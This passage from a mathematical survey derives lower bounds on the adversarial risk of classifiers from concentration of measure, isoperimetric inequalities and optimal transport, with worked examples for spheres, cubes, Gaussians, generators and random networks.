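The next table gives explicit bounds for four of them in their usual units. The first three come from Talagrand's paper. The fourth follows from an inequality in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025). There, the distance between two matrices is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their entries.

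| Space | Upper bound on $\alpha(b)$ | Distance at which the bound is 1% | Typical distance between two random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere in $n+1$ dimensions, along the surface | $\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)b^2/2}$ | $2.88/\sqrt{n-1}$ | 1.57 |
| Standard Gaussian in $n$ dimensions | $\tfrac12 e^{-b^2/2}$ | 2.80 | $\sqrt{2n}$ |
| $n$ independent coordinates, Hamming distance | $2e^{-b^2/n}$ | $2.30\sqrt{n}$ | $n/2$ for fair bits |
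| Rotations as $n \times n$ matrices | $e^{-(n-2)b^2/32}$ | $12.1/\sqrt{n-2}$ | $\sqrt{2n}$ |

One entry in the third column is constant and another grows with $n$, but they differ from the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule only in their units. Hamming distance runs from 0 to $n$, so dividing it by $n$ turns $2.30\sqrt{n}$ changes into a distance of $2.30/\sqrt{n}$. A standard Gaussian vector has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, so dividing by that length turns 2.80 into $2.80/\sqrt{n}$. Comparing the last two columns gives a measure that doesn't depend on units. At $n = 10{,}000$, the distances in the third column are 1.8%, 2.0%, 4.6% and 0.09% of the typical distance between two points.

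Daniely applies the result on rotations to convolutional networks with random weights. Suppose the network's activation functions are odd, so that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Then at least half of all rotated copies of an input have an output of zero or above, and at least half have an output of zero or below. By concentration, nearly every copy is close to one with the opposite sign. Rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new random weights for the first layer, so the conclusion holds with high probability for any fixed input. For an input with $n$ channels at each position, the perturbation needed to change the output's sign is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the input's length.

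Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that "natural" spaces are more likely to be Lévy families than not. But their examples all have either independent coordinates or a great deal of symmetry, and real data may have neither. For instance, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* finds that the classes in image datasets are strongly localised.

Concentration also depends on the metric. The uniform distribution on $[0,1]^n$ does not concentrate as $n$ grows if the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate. The inputs whose first coordinate is at most $1/2$ have measure one half, and expanding this set by $b$ adds only $b$ to its measure in any dimension. So $\alpha(b)$ is at least $1/2 - b$, although the cube's diameter is only 1. A hypothesis that errs exactly when the first coordinate is below 0.01 has an adversarial risk of only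 4.1% at a budget of 8/255. Under Euclidean distance, a budget of $b$ expands this error region by the same amount, but the cube's diameter is $\sqrt{n}$, so the budget needed to reach half of the inputs is a tiny fraction of the diameter when $n$ is large.

### Inputs with independent coordinates

The result for fair bits extends to product distributions, in which the coordinates are independent. The coordinates can be biased bits, real numbers or words, and each can have its own distribution. The adversary may replace any coordinate with any other possible value, and the budget $r$ limits how many it replaces.

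Talagrand proves that for every product distribution,

$$\text{AdvRisk}_r(h,c) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-r^2/n}}{\mu(E)}.$$

(He states the result for arbitrary sets. In general product spaces the Hamming distance to a measurable set may fail to be measurable, so he uses an outer probability where necessary.)

The proof bounds an exponential average. Let $D$ be the number of coordinates that the adversary must change to move a random input into $E$. Talagrand shows that for every $t > 0$,

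$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tD}\big] \le \frac{a(t)^n}{\mu(E)}, \qquad a(t) = \frac12 + \frac{e^t + e^{-t}}{4} \le e^{t^2/4}.$$

The argument adds one coordinate at a time. Write an input as $(x,\omega)$, where $\omega$ is its last coordinate. The adversary can leave $\omega$ alone and move $x$ into the slice $E(\omega)$, which contains every $x'$ such that $(x',\omega)$ is an error. Alternatively, it can spend one change on $\omega$ and move $x$ into $B$, the union of all the slices. If the bound holds for $n-1$ coordinates, the average of $e^{tD}$ over $x$ is at most

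$$a(t)^{n-1}\min\left(\frac{1}{\mu(E(\omega))},\ \frac{e^t}{\mu(B)}\right).$$

It remains to average over $\omega$. Let $g(\omega) = \mu(E(\omega))/\mu(B)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The induction goes through if the average of $\min(e^t, 1/g)$ times the average of $g$ is at most $a(t)$. In the worst case $g$ equals 1 half of the time and $e^{-t}$ the other half, and the product is then exactly $a(t)$. Finally, Markov's inequality gives

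$$\Pr[D \ge k] \le e^{-tk}\,\frac{e^{nt^2/4}}{\mu(E)},$$

and choosing $t = 2k/n$ produces the bound.

To raise the adversarial risk to $1-\gamma$, it is enough to change

$$r = \sqrt{n \ln\frac{1}{\mu(E)\,\gamma}}$$

coordinates, rounded up. Going from 1% error to 99% error takes about $3.04\sqrt{n}$ changes, or 304 out of 10,000. The general theorem, applied with $\alpha(b) \le 2e^{-b^2/n}$, would require $4.60\sqrt{n}$.

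Talagrand also proves a sharper bound, which leads to the budget with two square roots from the previous section. The two budgets are equal when the initial error equals the share of inputs that still can't be perturbed into an error, as when the error rises from 1% to 99%. Otherwise, the budget with two square roots is smaller.

Biased bits are easier to attack. If each bit is 1 with probability $p$, another result of Talagrand's replaces the factor $1/2$ inside each square root with $2p(1-p)$, up to a correction that vanishes for large $n$. At $p = 0.1$, raising the error from 1% to 99% takes about $1.82\sqrt{n}$ flips.

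His inequality also allows coordinates to have different weights. If changing coordinate $i$ adds $a_i$ to the distance, the factor $\sqrt{n}$ in the first budget becomes $\sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_n^2}$. This is small compared with the sum of the weights, unless a few large weights dominate that sum.

The coordinates can be anything, including the examples in a training set. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this to study poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the training data before learning starts. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm produces a bad hypothesis from 1% of random training sets of 10,000 examples. An adversary who sees the whole training set can raise that failure rate to 99% by replacing at most 304 examples with other correctly labeled ones.

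The weak point of all these results is the independence assumption. Neighbouring words in a document depend strongly on each other, as do neighbouring pixels in a photograph. An adversary that assumes a product distribution may also turn an input into a combination of values that never occurs in real data.

### Gaussian inputs

Let every input be a vector of $n$ independent standard normal coordinates, with Euclidean distance. The sets that grow least are half-spaces, each consisting of all points on one side of a flat boundary. Talagrand states the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality in a form that translates directly into

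$$\text{AdvRisk}_b(h,c) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(E)) + b\big).$$

The bound is exact when $E$ is a half-space. Only the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this coordinate has a standard normal distribution. With a risk of 1%, the boundary is 2.33 from the origin, and a budget of $b$ moves it $b$ closer.

The dimension determines how small the perturbation is relative to the input, although it does not appear in the formula. In $n$ dimensions, a typical input has length $\sqrt{n}$. A perturbation of length 2.33, enough to raise the error from 1% to 50%, is therefore 23% of a typical input's length in 100 dimensions and 2.3% in 10,000.

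The Gaussian case also shows where the general theorem loses precision. Here $\alpha(b)$ is exactly $1 - \Phi(b)$, and with this value the theorem gives the best possible budgets, 2.33 for an error of 50% and 4.65 for 99%. With the simpler bound $\tfrac12 e^{-b^2/2}$, they rise to 2.80 and 5.59. At smaller budgets, the theorem does not apply. At $b = 1$, for example, the concentration function is about 16%, far above a risk of 1%, but the isoperimetric inequality still guarantees an error of at least 9.2%.

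As printed, with a single square root, Theorem 3.7 implies that a budget of 3.96 is enough to raise the error from 1% to 99%. But if the error region is a half-space, the adversarial risk at that budget is only 94.8%.

### Why random noise of the same length usually fails

A bound on adversarial risk concerns the worst perturbation within the budget, but most perturbations of the same length have almost no effect. For a half-space error region with a risk of 1% in 10,000 dimensions, the table compares moving each input straight towards the boundary with adding noise of the same length in a random direction.

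| Length of the perturbation | Error, worst direction | Error, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.000% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 1.000% |
| 2.33 | 50% | 1.002% |
| 4.65 | 99% | 1.007% |
| 100 | 100% | 5.0% |

Random noise spreads its length over all 10,000 dimensions, and only one of them leads towards the boundary. Noise of length 2.33 typically moves an input about 0.02 in that dimension, as often away from the boundary as towards it. Even noise as long as the input itself raises the error only to 5%.

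The same holds for a single input near a flat boundary, whatever the distribution of the other inputs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an input at distance $b$ from the boundary and add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $t \ge b$. They prove that the noise carries the input across with probability at most

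$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{b^2}{t^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

In 10,000 dimensions, this probability is below $10^{-22}$ when the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary. It becomes substantial only when $t$ is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as $b$. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves the same $\sqrt{n}$ ratio between random and worst-case perturbations for flat boundaries. It also shows that the ratio falls to $\sqrt{n/m}$ when an adversary can choose the best direction only within a random $m$-dimensional subspace. An adversary who controls a random 1% of the dimensions can therefore succeed with a perturbation ten times as long as the shortest one.

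Sutton and colleagues tested how far trained networks follow this pattern. They trained networks to tell apart two classes of small colour images with 3,072 values each, and could fool the networks on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images, drawn from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack they had found. At least one of the 2,000 perturbations caused a mistake on 2.6% of the images when the radius was five times that length, and on 41% when it was ten times.

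These networks are more sensitive to noise than they would be if their boundaries were flat. For 3,072 dimensions and a ratio of ten, the formula above gives a success rate of at most one in ten million per attempt, so 2,000 attempts should succeed on no more than 0.02% of images. Either the boundaries curve around the images, or the attack algorithm missed much shorter perturbations. The results were closer to the theory on larger images with 150,528 values. A standard network was vulnerable to an attack on 94% of these images, but random noise up to ten times as long caused a mistake on only 2.5% of the vulnerable ones.

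A classifier can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still have an error very close to almost every input. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments on small colour images, adding noise during training greatly reduced the networks' accuracy without making them much less vulnerable to attack.

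## Bounds that hold even for a classifier without errors

The bounds so far all expand the classifier's error region. If that region is empty, the error-region risk is zero at every budget. Other theorems expand a different set, so they apply even to a classifier without errors.

Let $R$ be the set of all inputs that the classifier $h$ labels as one class, say "cat". An attack on a correctly labelled cat succeeds when it moves the input out of $R$. The set to expand is therefore the complement of $R$, where $h$ predicts some other class. If $R$ fills at most half of the space, its complement has measure at least one half, however accurate $h$ is. In the general theorem for concentrated spaces, the adversary needed a budget of $b_1$ to grow the error region to half of the space. Here the set has that size from the start, so the required budget no longer includes $b_1$ or depends on the initial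 error.

An attack now succeeds when $h(x')$ differs from the original label, which is the corrupted-instance definition. For a classifier without errors, this is the same as prediction change. The proof also needs a link between the measure of the space and the distribution of cats, because most of the space may contain no cats.

### Classes on a sphere

Shafahi and colleagues prove the result first for inputs on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, with distance measured along the surface. Let $V$ be the highest density of a class relative to the uniform distribution, so $V = 1$ for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere and $V = 2$ for one spread evenly over a hemisphere. Suppose $h$ assigns the class's label to at most half of the sphere. Then a random input from the class is either misclassified or within distance $b$ of an input with a different predicted label, with probability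 at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)b^2/2}.$$

For the proof, let $R$ be the region that receives the class's label. Its complement covers at least half of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, the complement's $b$-expansion is at least as large as that of a hemisphere, which leaves out at most a share

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)b^2/2}$$

of the surface. (The estimate given earlier for the sphere has $n-2$ in place of $n-1$ once dimensions are counted in the same way, which makes no practical difference in high dimension.) An input of the class is safe only if $h$ labels it correctly and gives every point within $b$ the same label. All safe inputs therefore lie outside the expansion, in a set with a share of at most $\delta$. The class is nowhere more than $V$ times as dense as the uniform distribution, so it puts a probability of at most $V\delta$ on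 that set.

For example, suppose two classes evenly fill opposite hemispheres and $h$ separates them perfectly along the equator. In 10,000 dimensions, a budget of 0.031 is enough to change the prediction on 99% of inputs, although two random points are typically 1.57 apart. This happens because almost all inputs lie close to the equator. Crossing it changes the true label too, so the new prediction is still correct.

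### The bound for the cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in the cube $[0,1]^n$. No simple shape is known to grow least in the cube at every size, so Shafahi and colleagues borrow the Gaussian inequality. If each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector passes through the normal distribution function $\Phi$, the result is uniform on the cube. The slope of $\Phi$ never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so this map shrinks all distances by a factor of at least 2.5. The Gaussian inequality then gives, for any set $A$ in the cube,

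$$\text{vol}(A_b) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{vol}(A)) + \sqrt{2\pi}\,b\big).$$

Let $U$ be the maximum density of the class on the cube, and suppose that $h$ assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube. Repeating the sphere argument with Euclidean distance shows that a random input of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within $b$ with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi b^2}}{2\pi b}.$$

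The published theorem has $e^{-2\pi b^2}$ in place of $e^{-\pi b^2}$. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports this as a typo and takes the form above from the proof. The printed version is false. Suppose $h$ labels an image bright when the average of its values exceeds one half. In high dimension, about $2.1 \times 10^{-12}$ of the cube is labelled bright and lies more than 2 from the boundary, but the printed formula allows at most $9.7 \times 10^{-13}$.

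With $b = 2$ and $U = 1$, the corrected bound is

$$1 - \frac{e^{-4\pi}}{4\pi} \approx 1 - 2.8 \times 10^{-7},$$

so fewer than three inputs in ten million are safe. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, a perturbation of length 2 changes each value by about 1.3/255 on average (root mean square).

However, $U = 1$ means the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. A classifier that assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube is then wrong on at least half of the class. For $h$ to make no errors, the class must fit inside a region of volume at most one half, which requires $U \ge 2$. The share of safe inputs is then at most $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the conclusion hardly changes.

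The condition on volume can fail for only one class, since two classes can't both fill more than half of the cube. The condition is necessary, because a classifier that labels everything "cat" never misclassifies a cat. Shafahi and colleagues also consider a classifier that may answer "don't know". If it gives that answer on most of the cube, the adversary can still make the classifier useless by perturbing inputs until it answers "don't know", even where the adversary can't produce a wrong label.

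An adversary may want one particular wrong label. The set to expand is then the region with that label, which may be small. By the volume formula, a budget of 0.93 is enough to reach a region that fills half of the cube from 99% of all points. If the region fills only 0.1% of the cube, the required budget rises to 2.16. The difference of 1.23 doesn't depend on the dimension, while the diameter of the cube grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which the extra budget needed to choose the label becomes negligible in high dimension.

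### How a high density empties the bound

The bound is useful only if $U$ is small compared with $2\pi b\,e^{\pi b^2}$. At $b = 2$ this limit is about 3.6 million.

| Maximum density $U$ | Guarantee at $b = 2$ | Budget for a 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99997% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 99.99994% | 1.04 |
| $10^{6}$ | 72% | 2.24 |
| $10^{100}$ | none | 8.6 |
| $10^{1000}$ | none | 27 |

Such densities are easy to reach in high dimension. For example, a class might be spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube inside $[0,1]^n$, with $n = 150{,}528$. If the smaller cube's sides are 0.01% shorter, $U$ is already around the limit of 3.6 million. If they are 1.5% shorter, $U$ is about $10^{1000}$.

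A class with high density can be safe from small perturbations, because a compact class may lie deep inside its region. Suppose one class consists of all images whose average value is above 0.6 and another of all images whose average is below 0.4, with each class distributed uniformly. A classifier that compares the average with one half makes no errors, and each label fills half of the cube. Changing the average by 0.1 takes a perturbation of length at least $0.1\sqrt{n}$, or about 39, so no shorter perturbation can change the prediction for an image from either class. The bound is consistent with this, since the density of either class exceeds $10^{3900}$ and the bound guarantees nothing for budgets below about 54.

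A high density doesn't prove that a classifier is safe from small perturbations. If all classes together fill a cube with sides 1.5% shorter than the original's, rescaling it to full size lets the theorem apply with much smaller densities. For localised classes, which occupy an exponentially small volume, $U$ grows exponentially with the dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that this growth can make the bound vacuous even when the perturbation budget grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

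Shafahi and colleagues also show that higher dimension does not by itself make robust classification harder. Replacing each pixel of an image with a $k \times k$ block of identical pixels multiplies the number of pixels by $k^2$ and all Euclidean distances by $k$. They prove that a perturbation budget of $b$ defeats every classifier on the small images with a given probability exactly when a budget of $kb$ does so on the large ones. This is because any classifier for large images can classify a small image once it is enlarged, and any classifier for small images can classify a large one once its blocks are averaged, which shrinks a perturbation by a factor of at least $k$. The perturbation needed is thus the same fraction of the image's length at every resolution.

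A class must contain at least one vulnerable input if it has positive density on a set of volume at least $\tfrac12 e^{-\pi b^2}$ and its label fills less than half of the cube. At $b = 10$, that volume is about $2 \times 10^{-137}$. The proof expands the class until it fills more than half of the cube and therefore overlaps a region with another label. This result is much weaker than the earlier one because it may apply to only a tiny fraction of the class.

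If the adversary may instead change at most $r$ of the $n$ input values by any amount, the guarantee is $1 - 2U e^{-r^2/n}$. With $U = 2$ and $n = 150{,}528$, changing 950 values is enough for a 99% guarantee.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi and colleagues avoid the density problem by using concentration in the space of a generator's inputs instead of the space of images. The generator is a function $g$ that turns a latent vector $z$ of $d$ independent standard normal numbers into an image $g(z)$. The latent vector might encode lighting and the shape of an object, for example. A classifier that labels images also labels latent vectors, because $z$ gets the label of $g(z)$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality therefore applies to the latent space, even if the images fill no volume in the space of images.

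Smoothness is needed to return to images. Suppose $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$, so that

$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|.$$

A latent step of length $t$ then changes the image by at most $Lt$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that $h$ outputs label $i$, and let $a_i = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$. For each label, expanding the set with all other labels by $t = b/L$ shows that a perturbation of length at most $b$ changes the prediction with probability at least

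$$\sum_i \Big[\Phi\big(a_i + b/L\big) - \Phi(a_i)\Big].$$

This formula doesn't depend on the true labels or the classifier's errors. The guarantee rises with the number of labels, because each label fills a smaller region. For equally common labels, the guarantees are as follows:

| Number of labels | Perturbation of length $L$ | Perturbation of length $2L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.3% | 95.4% |
| 10 | 88.7% | 99.5% |
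| 1,000 | 97.8% | 99.98% |

The bound is exact for two labels if a flat boundary separates them in the latent space and $g$ stretches all distances by a factor of $L$.

The latent part of the argument holds for any generator, but the generator must be smooth to ensure that a short latent step makes only a small change to the image. Without smoothness, the step could turn one photograph into a completely different one. The relative size of the perturbation depends on the number of latent dimensions, not the number of pixels. In the earlier example with $L = 1$ and 10,000 latent dimensions, a perturbation of length $2L$ was 2% of a typical image's length. With 100 latent dimensions, it is 20%.

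Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, using a generator with 100 latent dimensions. In the latent space, a step of 1.6% of the typical vector's length is enough to change the label of a quarter of the inputs. After allowing for how much the generator stretches distances, the figure for images is 10%. Perturbations of 0.2% changed the label of a quarter of the images for the most robust network they tested in 2018, so the bound left room for a 50-fold improvement.

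The theorem also allows generators with jumps. Fawzi and colleagues let any increasing function of the latent distance replace $L\,\|z-z'\|$, including one that stays above zero for arbitrarily short steps. This covers data in separate clusters and generators that use a different function for each class, but it gives no bound for image perturbations shorter than the jump. Such jumps are the main way a classifier could be robust despite the theorem. The bound applies to human labelling as much as to a network, so they argue that if human vision really is robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space cannot describe natural images.

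All perturbed images in this argument are outputs of the generator. An adversary who may leave the generator's range has more options, but a classifier can limit this advantage by giving every image the label of the nearest generated image. If a perturbation of length $\ell$ moves a generated image $x$ to an image $x'$ with another label, the generated image nearest to $x'$ shares the label of $x'$ and is at most $\ell$ from it, and therefore at most $2\ell$ from $x$. Leaving the range thus reduces the perturbation length needed to change the label by at most half.

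A single perturbation can also change the predictions of two classifiers. If they disagree on at most 1% of generated images and neither gives any label to more than 49% of them, then for at least 81% of images some perturbation of length $2L$ changes both predictions. Fawzi and colleagues prove this by expanding the set of inputs to which neither classifier gives the original label.

### Dohmatob's threshold

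Dohmatob (2018), in *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, makes an assumption about each class separately. Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in one class. It satisfies a transport-cost inequality with parameter $\sigma$ if every other distribution $\nu$ obeys

$$W_2(\nu, P) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,P)}.$$

The left side is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn $\nu$ into $P$. On the right side, KL is the relative entropy, which measures how different the two distributions are without regard to distance. The inequality holds for a Gaussian class whose standard deviation is at most $\sigma$ in every direction, so Dohmatob calls $\sigma$ the natural noise level. It also holds for a uniform distribution on a sphere of radius $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions, with $\sigma$ about $\rho/\sqrt{n}$. Transforming such a distribution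 with a function that stretches distances by at most a factor of $L$ gives a distribution that satisfies the inequality with $L\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$.

Let $B$ be the set of inputs that $h$ labels as some other class, and let $\mu = P(B)$ be the error on this class. Restricting $P$ to $B$ gives a distribution whose relative entropy from $P$ is exactly $\ln(1/\mu)$. The transport cost between them is therefore at most

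$$b_0 = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}.$$

Now let $S$ be the set of inputs from which the adversary cannot reach $B$ with budget $b$, and let $s = P(S)$. Restricting $P$ to $S$ gives a distribution within $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/s)}$ of $P$. Every point of $S$ is at least $b$ from $B$, so by the triangle inequality $b \le b_0 + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/s)}$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s \le e^{-(b-b_0)^2/(2\sigma^2)} \qquad \text{for } b \ge b_0.$$

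Accuracy under attack therefore falls at a Gaussian rate once the budget passes $b_0$, and at $2b_0$ it is no higher than the original error. The threshold $b_0$ is about $3.0\sigma$ for an error of 1% and $5.3\sigma$ for one in a million. The same transport argument shows that the average distance to $B$ is at most $b_0$. (Dohmatob's own bound on this average has an unnecessary extra term, and the version in the theorem omits the factor 2 inside the square root.)

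All these statements require $\mu > 0$. Dohmatob notes that $b_0$ is infinite for a classifier that makes no errors on the class, although the abstract refers to "any classifier". Dohmatob presents the results of Fawzi and colleagues as special cases, but this is only partly true because their results also cover classifiers without errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) places the theorem among results that derive vulnerability from ordinary test error.

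The threshold depends on the error only through a logarithm, but it can still be large when classes are well separated, because the error can then be extremely small. Consider two equally likely Gaussian classes with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and centres $20\sigma$ apart. The classifier that splits them halfway errs with probability $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$, so $b_0$ is $10.3\sigma$. That is slightly more than the $10\sigma$ from either centre to the boundary, and about as large a budget as anyone would expect the attack to need.

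Dohmatob also states a version for an adversary who may change every feature by a small amount, with the threshold divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This version is false for some classifiers. Suppose the class is Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, and $h$ errs exactly when the first feature is more than $2.33\sigma$ below its mean, which happens 1% of the time. The stated result implies that changing each feature by up to $0.061\sigma$ can raise the error to at least 99%. But $h$ depends only on the first feature, so the error rises to only 1.2%.

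The 2020 paper gives a bound that holds even if the classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. The bound comes from pairing inputs from two equally common classes so that as many pairs as possible are at most $2b$ apart. When two paired inputs are that close, the adversary can move both to their midpoint. Any classifier gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for one of the two original inputs. If a share $s$ of pairs is this close, every classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at least $s/2$. If no two inputs from different classes are within $2b$ of each other, the bound is zero.

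### Counting all possible images

There are finitely many possible digital images of a given size, so a class can be measured by counting its images. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, call a predicted class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. If an image has $N$ values (pixels times colour channels), they prove that for every $t > 0$, the share of images in an interesting class that keep their label under all changes to at most $2 + t\sqrt{N}$ values is below $2e^{-2t^2}$.

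The proof again uses isoperimetry on strings, but each position can take many values instead of two. The images that keep their label form a set whose expansion stays inside the class. This set must be a small share of the class, because otherwise its expansion would be larger than the class itself. The result therefore holds for very small classes too, without a loss like the factor $U$.

For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{N}$ is 388, and changing 633 values, or 0.4% of them, is enough to change the prediction on more than 99% of any interesting class. No general bound can be of smaller order than $\sqrt{N}$. Dai and Gifford show this with a classifier that compares the sum of all values with half of the maximum possible sum. For at least half of the images in one of its classes, changing any 46 values leaves the prediction the same. Their bound rules this out for 325 values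 in any interesting class.

They also derive a Euclidean version that depends on colour depth. With 8 bits per value, a perturbation of length 6.3 is enough to change the classifier's output for 99% of an interesting class at this resolution, where the image space has a diameter of 388. The bound falls as colour depth increases.

The percentages in these results count every possible image equally, and nearly all possible images look like random static. For the classifier that compares brightness, 99% of all images have an average value within 0.002 of one half, so they lie very close to the boundary. A photograph with an average value of 0.6 lies much farther away. Each changed value can lower the sum by at most 1, so an adversary must change more than 15,000 values to alter the photograph's label. This is over 20 times the number of changes that, by the theorem, is enough for most of the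 class. The theorem still holds for this classifier because it allows rare exceptions, and natural images could all be among them with little effect on the percentages.

Dai and Gifford also apply the result to people. They imagine a person who gives each image on a monitor a label or none, while a computer ensures that repeated images get the same answer. If at least half of all possible images receive no label, the labelled ones form an interesting class. Changing a small number of values would then turn most images the person would label into ones they would not. These changes may be visible, since altering 633 values can mean completely recolouring 211 pixels, enough to draw a line nearly across the image. But this result, too, covers only most of the images a person might label, and the photographs people actually see may be exceptions.

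### Networks with random weights

For random convolutional networks, Daniely keeps the input fixed and needs no data distribution. The isoperimetric inequality applies instead to rotations of the random first-layer weights, which have the same effect on the output as rotating the input. If the activation functions are odd, nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the output the opposite sign.

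Suppose each position of the input $x$ holds a vector of $k$ channels, with $k$ even so that reversing all signs counts as a rotation. Daniely proves that with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$, the output is zero or a perturbation of length at most

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{k-2}}\,\|x\|$$

changes its sign. For a probability of 99%, $\tau$ must be about 13. The perturbation is then guaranteed to be below 10% of the input's length only if there are about 17,000 channels. A colour photograph has three channels, so the theorem gives no useful bound for it. The guarantee is better for inputs whose vectors point in many different directions, by a factor of up to $\sqrt{\min(k, m)}$ for $m$ positions.

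With odd activations, only the first layer has to be random and convolutional, and the later layers can have any depth or width. The common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not odd. For ReLU networks, Daniely's proof that both signs occur on a reasonable share of rotations requires random weights in every layer, a fixed number of layers and enough channels. The resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

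Daniely and Mehalel remove the dependence on the number of channels alone. For an input $x$ with $N$ values in total, most of them not close to zero, they prove that a perturbation of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$ changes the sign of the output with probability at least 95%. This is the best possible order, since even a random linear classifier typically has its boundary at about that distance. Their proof shows that the gradient of the output is large at $x$ and changes little nearby, so a single step along it is enough to change the sign. They require smooth activations, a fixed number of layers and a number of channels that does not rise too much from one layer to the next. Earlier work had reached the same order for fully connected networks, where every unit receives the whole output of the previous layer. Daniely and Mehalel credit Montanari and Wu with removing all restrictions on width in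 that case.

These theorems give a probability over the weights for one fixed input. Training selects weights that are far from typical random ones, so it could in principle remove this weakness wherever the distribution of inputs allows a robust classifier.

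## Distributions on which a robust classifier exists

Suppose inputs come from two balls of radius 1, one for each class, whose centres are 10 apart, and a classifier labels each point by the nearer centre. Every input is then at least 4 from the decision boundary, so an adversary who can move inputs by less than 4 cannot succeed under any of the three definitions, in any number of dimensions.

A classifier that already makes mistakes need not make more under attack either. If a third ball holds 1% of the inputs, with its centre 10 from both of the others, and the classifier mislabels that ball and its surroundings, the error is 1% both without an attack and at every budget below 4. The theorem for concentrated spaces gives no bound here because the distribution isn't concentrated. One large ball and the small one together hold 50.5% of the inputs, and expanding them by less than 8 adds no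 other inputs. At those distances the concentration function is therefore at least 49.5%, far above the 1% risk.

The gap between the classes matters more than their shape. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* notes that a corrupted-instance risk of zero is possible only if the classes are at least $2b$ apart. If they are closer or overlap, some error may be unavoidable, and for two classes an exact formula gives the amount.

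### The least possible risk for two classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, derived the formula from the theory of how to move one distribution onto another at the least cost. Let the two classes be equally likely, with distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$. A pairing draws an input $X_0$ from the first class together with a partner $X_1$ from the second. Each follows its own class distribution, but the two may depend on each other in any way. Let $D_b$ be the smallest probability, over all pairings, that partners are more than $2b$ apart. The lowest corrupted-instance risk that any classifier can achieve is then

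$$\min_h \text{AdvRisk}^{\text{CI}}_b(h) = \tfrac12\,(1 - D_b).$$

The distance is $2b$ because the adversary can move partners within $2b$ of each other to the same point. By the pairing argument of the previous section, no classifier can have a lower error than the formula gives. At $b = 0$, partners must coincide, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error.

To show that some classifier does this well, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which expresses $D_b$ through sets instead of pairings:

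$$D_b = \sup_{A \text{ closed}} \big[P_1(A) - P_0(A_{2b})\big].$$

For any closed set $A$, a classifier can output 1 on the expansion $A_b$ and 0 elsewhere. The adversary cannot move a class 1 input in $A$ out of $A_b$, so the error on class 1 is at most $1 - P_1(A)$. It can move a class 0 input into $A_b$ only from within $A_{2b}$, so the error on class 0 is at most $P_0(A_{2b})$. The average of the two errors is at most $\tfrac12\big(1 - [P_1(A) - P_0(A_{2b})]\big)$, and minimizing this bound over $A$ gives the formula.

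In a small example on a line, class 0 consists of the points 0, 1, 2 and 6, and class 1 of the points 3, 4, 9 and 10, all equally likely. With a budget of 1, two points are close if they are at most 2 apart. In class 1, only 3 and 4 are close to a point of class 0, so when each point of class 0 is paired with a point of class 1, at most two of the four pairs can be close. Pairing 3 with 1 and 4 with 2 gives two close pairs, so $D_b = 1/2$ and the least possible risk is 1/4. A classifier that outputs 1 only above 7.5 attains this risk, because it is wrong about 3 and 4 but no attack within the budget changes its answer on the other six points.

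A classifier that labels all eight points correctly does worse under attack. The adversary can move 2 to 3 and 3 to 2, causing an error each time. It can also move both 4 and 6 to 5, where the classifier must mislabel one of them. The adversarial risk is therefore at least 3/8.

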